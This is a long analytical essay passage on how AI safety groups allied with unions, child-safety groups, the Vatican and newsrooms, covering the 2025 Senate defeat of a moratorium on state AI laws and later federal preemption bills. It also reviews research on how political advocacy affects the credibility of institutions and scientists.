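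Critics who use the courts to demand a company's documents risk having to hand over their own, because the same procedure is open to both sides. A large developer can pay lawyers for years, but a group with three or four employees may have to stop its other work to search old emails. The risk of a subpoena is another reason to disclose funding early.

Musk's lawsuit continued after the settlement with the states, and in January 2026 the judge ruled that a jury should hear it. His suit is an awkward way to argue for safety, because a victory would also help a competitor. Public officials have a better claim to represent everyone else, but they can choose which cases to bring, and in most American states they have to win elections.

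SB 53 became law in September 2025, despite the pressure on one of its main supporters. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for systems with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed that reading and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general decides whether to take the company to court, because the law gives watchdog groups no right to sue.

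## Case reports: churches, unions, child-safety groups and newsrooms

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which might have prevented California's SB 53 from ever taking effect. AI safety groups had campaigned against the ban together with unions, civil rights organisations, bereaved parents and right-wing broadcasters.

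These allies each have a public following, which a standards committee lacks. They also worry about AI for their own reasons, and the risk of catastrophe is rarely the main one.

### Who opposed the ban

The first large protest came from the left. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) describes a letter to House leaders from more than 140 organisations. It lists the Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google's parent company, among the signers. Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025), which advises parents on films, apps and games, announced another letter from 77 groups. It led the effort with the children's group Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

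Conservatives objected too. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among the opponents. By the time of the vote, the opponents also included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

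| Opponents | What they mainly wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | State laws on products that harm children |
| Civil rights groups | Limits on discrimination by automated systems |
| Unions, teachers and artists | Jobs, pay and control over their own work |
| Governors, attorneys general and state legislators | The right of states to make law |
| Populist conservatives | Families and conservatives against large technology companies |
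| AI safety groups | State rules for the most capable models |

AI safety groups did much of the organising. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) among the organisers of a letter from state legislators. ARI, which Leicht calls the premier safety advocacy group, also helped coordinate the appeals to senators counted in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025).

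The organisers argued mostly on their allies' terms. In a letter to the Senate, Common Sense Media, Encode, ARI and others cited the harm that earlier unregulated technology had done to children, and closed by asking senators to protect families. Encode's name came first on a similar letter about eating disorders, self-harm and scams, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, posted on her website. Neither letter made it apparent that some of the organisers worry about human extinction.

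### How the vote reached 99 to 1

Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted the ban, had to fit it into a budget bill. Such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the "Byrd Rule" limits it to provisions that mainly concern the budget. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) explains that Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband. Opponents then warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million the bill set aside for AI. Rural states care about broadband even if they have no view on AI.

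Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove the ban, they needed four Republicans to join them. Obsolete reported that Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had asked for its removal and that two more Republicans had doubts, so the outcome depended on a few senators.

Cruz tried to win Blackburn back by shortening the ban to five years and exempting some state laws. The exemptions covered child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate an artist's voice. Advocates quickly argued that a loophole would still put those protections at risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, claimed the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

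Meanwhile, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis spent the day urging viewers to phone their senators. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban altogether.

After losing her support, Cruz backed her amendment himself. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him admitting that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The 99 votes in favor are weak evidence of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because most Republicans lost nothing by joining a side that had already won.

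### What the safety groups can claim

Those involved tend to credit their own side. Republican staff and conservative lobbyists told The Verge that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, praised Blackburn for "leading the charge" and called it a win for Republican governors, according to WPLN. Cruz blamed "outside interests", and the culprits he listed in PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* include China and the leader of a teachers' union. He also thought his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it.

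If Cruz is right about Blackburn, the most important question is what changed her mind. She said the moratorium's language didn't protect the people who most needed protection, and she wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy first. *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*, a LessWrong post, argues that concern about such present harms may have made the difference. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, another LessWrong post, criticizes Blackburn for focusing on the wrong threats but accepts her reasoning about the ban.

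The safety groups probably helped by bringing organisations together early and by belonging to the network that attacked the compromise within days. But the governors, Demand Progress and Bannon would all have opposed the ban without them. Leicht credits Bannon and Blackburn, and thinks the contribution of the protest group PauseAI was tiny by comparison.

Even a small contribution from the safety groups could have been worthwhile. If they raised the chance of defeating the ban from 60% to 65%, to use invented figures, that would have been well worth a few months' work by a few small organisations, because the defeat left California free to pass SB 53 and New York free to pass its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The coalition replaced the safety argument with other arguments, but it still achieved something the safety groups badly needed.

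### Blocking bills and writing one

In November 2025, supporters of a ban tried again, seeking to add one to the annual defence bill. House members protested in a letter that this would "quietly jam through" a rejected idea (Matsui, 2025). Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organisations to oppose the ban, including Friends of the Earth and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Congress left it out of the bill.

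President Trump then acted without Congress, through an executive order that calls to senators couldn't stop. The order, issued on 11 December, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued that the president can't cancel state laws by himself (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But Colorado, facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

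The alliance faced a harder choice in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden many state laws for three years. In return, it offered a federal version of the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI, better enforcement and more money for the government's AI testing centre. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought its safety gains were real and that safety advocates should at least have found the decision difficult.

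Instead, prominent safety groups rejected the draft. ARI paid for advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. Demand Progress organised a letter opposing the draft, signed by the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and many other groups. It argued that the draft would give technology executives what they most wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticised the draft for doing too little about advanced AI, so the opposition wasn't only about state powers.

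Leicht's explanation is that the alliance was built to block things. Its members can oppose a bill for different reasons, but to support one they have to agree on what to give up. A union, for example, has no reason to trade away a state law on automated management for better testing of models that its members will never see. If six members each have a 70% chance of finding a given compromise acceptable, and their views are independent, all six will accept it only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

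He doubts the draft would have passed anyway. He worries more that other politicians will learn not to propose unusual bargains on AI, because doing so gets them attacked in advertisements by people who supposedly share their concern.

The alliance was also betting that waiting would bring a better offer, which so far looks fairly good. Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from giving them new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep stricter laws and would lose only weaker ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The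 new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

That outline contains much of what both the safety groups and their allies want, which suggests that the June draft was not the best deal available. But an election produced the improvement, and Obernolte had not agreed to the outline by the end of November. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to pass a bill. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, so the alliance's conservative members could matter more for passing a law than they did for blocking one.

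A different compromise could split the alliance. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association proposed in November that the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a similar proposal from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Such a compromise would let child-safety groups keep nearly everything they fought for, while AI safety groups would depend on one federal law and its enforcers.

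### What unions and child-safety groups want for themselves

Unions mostly ask for control over how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI. SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of actors. In California, unions backed a 2025 bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

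None of this would stop a company from training a dangerous model. A contract that protects every screenwriter's job doesn't reduce the risk that a model helps somebody make a pathogen. But unions and AI safety advocates want some of the same things. Whistleblower protections help both warehouse workers and safety researchers, and SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic harm. Unions of AI company employees could go further, because their members can refuse to do the work. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to unionise over the sale of AI to militaries.

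Unions also make their own arrangements with AI companies. In July 2025, the month of the Senate vote, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union had a good reason to accept, since teachers have to deal with AI in their classrooms, but the funding will make it a little harder to campaign against those companies. Because members pay their unions to pursue aims related to work, unions have mostly put those older aims ahead of AI safety.

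Child-safety groups use methods closer to those of the AI safety field. They want companies to test products before release, report harm and pay for it, and they can cite families who have been harmed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot. A rule that holds a developer accountable for that death could also establish that developers are responsible for what their models do. Age checks, another common demand, would not reduce catastrophic risk.

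Child-safety groups can also settle separately with AI companies. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. An agreement with the largest chatbot company is a success for a group that wants safer chatbots for children, but a safety group that had hoped to use the issue to constrain OpenAI had an ally that never shared that purpose. Child-safety groups narrowed the safety aim to one group of users more than they discarded it.

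### What the Vatican has published, and whom it has met

The Catholic Church took up AI through its teaching on work and human dignity. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on how AI differs from human intelligence. Most of it concerns subjects such as education, health care, labour and war, but it also warns that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

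Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has spoken about AI repeatedly. That year he wrote to a congress on AI and medicine (*Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2025) and addressed Catholic universities and a papal foundation (*Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*, 2025). His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed in May 2026. An encyclical is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, and a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* attributes much of the encyclical's importance to this step up in authority.

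The encyclical calls for AI to be "disarmed", for strict limits on its use in war, and for robust regulation. It also states that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs. At its presentation, Pope Leo XIV admitted that the Church has no technical answers (Vatican, *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, 2026). He offered "a wisdom concerning the human" instead. Two months later, the Vatican sent a message about the encyclical to a UN summit on AI (Holy See Press Office, 2026). In August, Leo spoke to Catholic politicians (Leo XIV, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

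The Vatican's contacts with AI researchers are public. Speakers from Anthropic, Google and Palantir joined Vatican officials at a conference in June 2025, according to USCCB's *Pope: Intelligence is seeking life's true meaning*. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies how models work inside, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. The Church had invited him, and Leo XIV thanked him for accepting "our invitation" in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). Olah spent much of his speech warning about job losses, according to the Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*. In July, the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of the encyclical.

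The clearest link to the safety movement was a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life held with the Future of Life Institute on 30 October 2026. The institute is the group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* lists the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who met the Vatican's new commission on AI. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект* reports that Russell told them leading developers admit a large chance that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines. The day ended with a short film about the AI race that the institute helped make. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* calls the institute a co-sponsor but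 gives no funding figures.

Leo received the researchers that morning. *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026) makes five points: people can still choose how AI develops; machines are tools, not persons; decisions about life and force need human control; everyone should share the benefits; and the world now needs institutions that can enforce principles it already has. Leo valued a reliable system above a very powerful one whose effects nobody can predict or control. Marcus, who took part in the meeting, endorses all five points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

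This is close to what many safety researchers want, but none of the points mentions extinction. Leo supported each point with paragraphs from an encyclical he had published five months earlier, so they can't have come from the meeting. He also opposed legal rights for AI systems, which some people in the safety field, including researchers at Anthropic, are much less certain about. The Church has kept the demand for human control but changed the reason for it. Safety researchers want control mainly because people might lose it for good, while Leo wants it because a person must answer for every serious decision, even when the machine works perfectly.

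Meghan Sullivan, who directs an ethics institute, told The Star (*To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI, look at the man*, 2026) that she often meets developers who think only a few hundred people matter now, namely those who build frontier models and the politicians who could regulate them. She reads the encyclical as a rebuttal of that view. The criticism also applies to the safety field, because many of its strategies depend on the same small group of people.

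Being Pope has not kept Leo out of political fights. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in an admirer's newsletter called Letters from Leo, describes how the investor Marc Andreessen mocked him online in November 2025 and then deleted the post. Peter Thiel, another investor, accused him in June 2026 of working for Chinese communists. According to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026), Leo told reporters in September that experts' warnings about AI were not "fake news", while Trump has called such warnings a "hoax".

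Trump's attack on Leo's foreign-policy judgement, however, was about the war in Iran. A safety advocate who works with the Church gains an ally that AI companies can't easily intimidate, but also gets drawn into its quarrels that have nothing to do with AI. Experiments are needed to find out how a papal statement affects what people believe about AI.

### Reporters paid by a foundation

Newsrooms reach the public without asking people to act. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that has placed reporters at outlets including Time and NBC News. Each outlet gets a specialist it might not have been able to afford. Tarbell also publishes Transformer.

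Tarbell's firewall separates money from editing. Donors give to Tarbell, which supports the reporter, but the host newsroom assigns and edits the work. Neither Tarbell nor its donors may direct the stories. NBC News notes Tarbell's support on a fellow's author page.

Critics of the programme complain that people who fund campaigns for AI regulation are also paying for news about the companies they want regulated. Its defenders reply that no donor sees or changes a story, and that foundations pay for a lot of journalism. AP's report on the October meeting in Rome ends with a note that the Lilly Endowment funds AP's religion coverage and that AP alone is responsible for the content. AI companies also give money to news organisations. OpenAI has licensing deals with several large publishers, and it and Microsoft have paid for fellowships that bring AI specialists into American newsrooms.

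This reply addresses the content of stories but not their number. Suppose a newspaper's only AI reporter writes 50 stories a year, and a funded fellow writes 50 more. Even if every story is accurate and fair, and no donor has seen any of them, readers now get twice as much about AI and perhaps less about housing. A donor who believes AI is the most important subject in the world has gained something valuable without breaching the firewall. The fellow may also wonder who will employ her next, since many jobs for AI specialists depend on the same few donors.

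Readers still benefit if the extra stories are good, and Transformer's criticism of the safety field's insularity shows that a funded publication can annoy its funders' friends. If the firewall works, donors also can't count on the coverage to support their views. A fellow might discover that a safety group exaggerated its evidence, and the newsroom should publish that. Newsrooms therefore cover AI risk to find out what is true and interesting, rather than to campaign. The funding would be easier to defend if newsrooms disclosed it beside each relevant story rather than only on an author page.

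### Borrowing a public or building one

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks that safety groups should be very careful about mobilising people at all, and predicts that a mass movement would drift away from its purpose. Safety policy has to change as the technology does, and a movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something useless. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. An AI safety movement has no agreed way to tell whether it should change course, because catastrophes that didn't happen can't be counted. People who joined because they dislike technology companies or fear for their jobs would then push demands of their own.

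He also warns about support that looks manufactured. Davis's 3,000 callers averaged only 60 per state, but a senator took them seriously because she assumed they stood for many more voters. Sixty callers represent 30,000 angry voters if one in 500 phones, but only about 60 if organisers have recruited nearly everyone who cares. Once politicians suspect that organisers have done this, they will discount later calls, including those from people nobody organised. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already track the money behind safety advocacy and dismiss much of what they can link to its main funders.

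He prefers narrow groups that really represent somebody, and gives Encode's work for young people as an example. This reduces the risk of drift, but it depends on the group being sincere about its cause. A youth group that worked on abusive images mainly to build support for frontier regulation would still be manufacturing support, only on a smaller scale and less visibly.

In *The Flood*, Leicht sets out the electoral case for a broad base before disagreeing with it. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so safety advocates can either join that alliance on its terms or give their money to some other cause. The moratorium supports this view, since experts' arguments about catastrophe would hardly have persuaded Blackburn. November's election does too, as Lau and colleagues cite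 an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But voters who dislike a data centre may have no interest in testing models, and a politician can satisfy them without doing anything about catastrophic risk.

Campaign spending is making the choice more urgent. In 2026, two political networks fought over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, which has ties to ARI and received money from Anthropic, supported Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. Bores became better known but lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. Leicht reports that congressional leaders now encourage members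 not to take positions on AI, because any race that attracts this money turns into a fight about AI.

He expects much more money for AI policy, because employees of AI companies will become rich when their employers sell shares to the public, and many want to spend the money on this work. He would spread it over many separate organisations, including conservative and pro-technology ones, in line with his advice to safety groups.

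Spreading the money would make each recipient less dependent on one donor, but it wouldn't hide where the money came from. The donors earned it at companies Congress may regulate, and many will still own shares in them. A union or church that accepts a large gift from these donors will have to explain it to members who joined for different reasons.

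## Experiments and surveys on credibility and backlash

A safety advocate who briefs a bishop or funds a university centre assumes that people who trust the institution will listen when it speaks about AI, and will still trust it afterwards. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly on climate change, nuclear weapons and elections, and rarely on AI.

Several of these studies measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. When two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, their answers overlap almost completely. A difference of 0.8 is large for this kind of research.

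### Pope Francis and the climate

In June 2015, Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical that described action on climate change as a moral duty. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used telephone interviews with 2,755 Americans, about half of them interviewed before the encyclical's release and half in the two weeks after. The study oversampled Catholics and compared people who had heard about the encyclical with people who had not.

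On average, people who had heard about the encyclical were as concerned about climate change as people who hadn't. But liberals who had heard about it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also found the Pope less credible on climate than those who didn't. Li and colleagues suggest that these Catholics resolved the conflict between the Pope and their political allies by deciding that he had little authority on this subject.

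The effects were small, with coefficients of about 0.1 for the polarising pattern, compared with 0.32 for political leaning itself. The comparison also doesn't prove that the encyclical changed anybody's mind, because people with strong views on climate may have been more likely to notice it. To check, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed before and after the encyclical. The 175 who learned about it between interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate, but their opinion of the Pope's credibility did shift to fit their politics. The evidence that the encyclical lowered Francis's standing somewhat among conservatives is therefore better than the evidence that it made them more sceptical about climate change.

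According to a later analysis of the same research centre's before-and-after interviews, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), people accepted or rejected the message depending on how credible they found the Pope. Their politics affected how credible they found him, so he had little trust independent of politics among the people the cause most needed to persuade.

The message also had limited reach. Only 29% of those interviewed after the release of the pope's document had heard about it. Li and colleagues cite a July survey in which 40% of American Catholics had heard about it. The pope can't make priests preach about a document, and only 23% of that group, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass.

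The same may apply to Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, but Americans are much less divided over AI than they were over climate change. Before *Laudato si'* appeared, 62% of Catholic Democrats and only 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that humans were causing climate change. Conservative Catholics who worry about AI don't yet have to choose between their party and the Pope. That could change if Leo's quarrels with Trump lead Republicans to treat AI safety as their opponents' cause.

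### The American bishops and the arms race

An older case is somewhat more encouraging. In 1983, the American Catholic bishops published *The Challenge of Peace*, a letter against the nuclear arms race. *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (Wald, 1992) used polls to look for its effect and found that Catholics turned sharply but briefly against military spending. The letter most influenced Catholics with strong ties to the Church, who had historically been more nationalistic than other Catholics.

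The sociologist Andrew Greeley had already reported a 20% increase in Catholic opposition to weapons spending in the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. By 1985, the gap between Catholics and Protestants in a separate Gallup series was back to about 5 percentage points, roughly its size before the bishops' letter. The bishops' influence on opinion therefore seems to have lasted less than two years.

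These polls are a weak test. The survey asked about spending on "the military, armaments and defense", but the letter was mainly about nuclear weapons. In 1984, the survey also tried different wordings, and two other researchers found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants on only one of them. They thought the apparent effect might be an accident of wording, but Wald argues that the wording that showed the difference was the most precise. The survey also used a new sample each year, so it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

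As in 2015, many churchgoers missed the message. Four years after the letter, less than a third of Catholics said they were familiar with it, and in a survey of one diocese only 10% of parishioners had learned about it from the pulpit. In 1989, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor discuss nuclear disarmament, compared with more than 70% who had received guidance on abortion, homelessness or sexual behaviour. Parish priests mostly kept to the subjects they already cared about, and safety advocates should expect the same with AI.

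Wald's notes mention an experiment and a survey in which knowing that the letter came from the bishops made people neither more nor less likely to accept its content. If that is right, the letter's influence came from its arguments and publicity, and the bishops helped mainly by attracting attention. An AI safety group could get some of that benefit from any institution that newspapers readily cover.

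An effect that fades within two years is still useful if a decision comes soon. Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws, for example, needed angry callers for only a few days. But a campaign for a law that takes five years to pass would need the bishops to speak again.

### When *Nature* chose a candidate

Francis lost some credibility by taking a position that his conservative followers disliked. Scientific institutions run the same risk, and researchers can measure it more precisely in experiments, because they decide who learns about the institution's position.

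In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 Americans. A random half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was among the world's most prestigious journals.

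| Outcome | Change among Trump supporters | Change among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

*Changes are in standard deviations.*

The loss of trust also affected what people did. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the redesign asked for an article from *Nature*, and the figure was about 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Yet the endorsement barely changed participants' opinions of how Biden or Trump would have handled the pandemic.

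Before showing participants the messages, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an institution's credibility. A standards body or an actuarial society is attractive because nobody expects it to take sides, but that also means it could lose the most trust if it does.

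Trust in scientists generally also fell, which is evidence for Leicht's claim that organisations share a reputation. It fell only about 15% to 25% as much as trust in *Nature*, so reputations can be partly shared. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran the analysis in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence that trust in other scientists fell. Zhang also warns that a less famous journal might not affect the reputation of science at all.

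Participants answered immediately after reading the message, so Zhang doesn't know how long the distrust lasted. The experiment also shows only how people react when they learn about an endorsement, and many readers of an ordinary journal would never learn about one.

### Scientists who argue for a policy

An earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, seems to contradict this. Its 1,235 American participants each read a short biography of an invented expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts under his name. One post only reported a scientific finding, and others urged action on climate change or supported a specific policy.

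Wilson's credibility stayed high even when he argued for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that readers became more suspicious only when he supported building nuclear power plants. The researchers also found no harm to climate scientists as a group. But these results are averages, and conservatives reacted more negatively to the advocacy, according to a summary from Massey University.

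A Dutch study found that advocacy slightly increased a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave almost 1,000 people a text about making gardens greener, written either neutrally or as advocacy. The advocate scored 5.3 for credibility and the neutral scientist 5.1, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Few people have much to lose from greener gardens, so the result may not apply to a scientist who wants to stop a company from releasing its best product.

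In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues varied the scientist's position and the topic, which was flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. Supporting a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. Readers responded partly to what they thought the scientist wanted, and believing that the scientist was trying to serve the public helped the scientist's credibility. An adjacent institution may therefore have some protection against losing credibility if its reason for caring about AI is easy to see, as an insurer's is.

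### Why the results differ

*Nature* backed a politician, while Wilson backed policies. Zhang explains the difference with a scale proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, on which a scientist's professional risk rises the more their advocacy depends on values. Supporting a carbon limit is partway along the scale, and telling people how to vote is near the high-risk end.

The size and design of the experiments could also explain some of the difference in results. Across everyone Zhang analysed, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by an average of only about 0.27 standard deviations, because Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Kotcher's team had roughly 200 readers for each post, and a comparison between two groups of that size would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. The average loss of trust in scientists generally was about 0.02, which is far too small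 for such a study to detect. Wilson's advocacy might therefore have slightly reduced conservatives' trust in climate scientists without the study detecting it.

The dates also matter, because Kotcher's team designed its experiment in 2014, before Trump's presidency and the pandemic, while Zhang's participants answered in 2021. Kotcher's scientist was also invented and so had no history, whereas many readers already had opinions about the politics of the real journal in Zhang's study.

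The safest reading is that an institution working on AI can support a specific test or reporting rule with little risk to its credibility, as long as people don't associate the rule with one party. Endorsing candidates is much riskier. The political networks that spent heavily on the Bores campaign can take that risk because they exist to influence elections, but a university or standards body that joined them could damage its other work for years.

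### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Some safety advocates hope that groups such as PauseAI will make more cautious organisations look reasonable, while others fear guilt by association. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect of radical flanks in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*).

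In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group. Some read that it had a moderate agenda, such as better conditions on farms, and others read that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. Its tactics also varied, from peaceful marches to blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment used climate groups, and its radical activists damaged property and threw stones at fossil fuel employees' cars.

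In both experiments, support for the moderate group was higher when the other group used radical tactics. In the climate experiment it rose from 69 to 73 points, and the increase in each experiment was about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, so people identified with it more. Participants' party loyalty made no difference, and their support for the wider cause did not fall.

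In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by about half a standard deviation, over three times what the moderate group gained. A radical agenda reduced that support by more than twice as much as radical tactics did, and it did not reliably raise support for the moderate group. The best-known radical groups in AI mostly combine an ambitious demand, such as halting development, with peaceful protest. These results give little reason to think that the demand alone will help a standards committee look moderate.

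Simpson and colleagues admit that their design may favour a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. With a longer gap, they might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood. Nobody in the experiment was trying to conflate the two groups, but opponents of AI regulation have reason to conflate moderate and radical critics of AI. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, for example, a politician could blame anyone who had called AI dangerous. If Leicht is right that outsiders see AI safety organisations as one group, they may not recognise a separate moderate group to prefer.

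An institution known for something other than AI safety is better placed to benefit from the contrast with radical activists. Few people will link an insurance company to a man who throws a firebomb, but a church or union that has shared a platform with radical activists would find it harder to distance itself afterwards.

### What voters learn from politicians

The reviewer who gave Ngo's essay a score of zero expected AI to divide the parties whatever safety advocates did. Research on climate suggests that politicians cause much of the division between parties. Merkley and Stecula trace part of Republicans' climate scepticism to Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that public scepticism, including among Republicans, changed along with party leaders' messages in the news, especially those from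 Democrats. To test whether such messages could cause the change, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence that industry's misinformation campaign reached the public directly. Think tanks that doubted climate science could still have had an indirect effect by persuading Republican politicians, who then influenced their voters.

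The polls and news coverage show only a correlation. Democrats may have talked about climate more when a bill was close to a vote, and the bill itself could have annoyed Republicans. But *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports the general idea by comparing doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Conservatives who follow the news closely are more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. A general distrust of science can't easily explain that difference, but it fits with politicians arguing about climate policy often and about evolution rarely.

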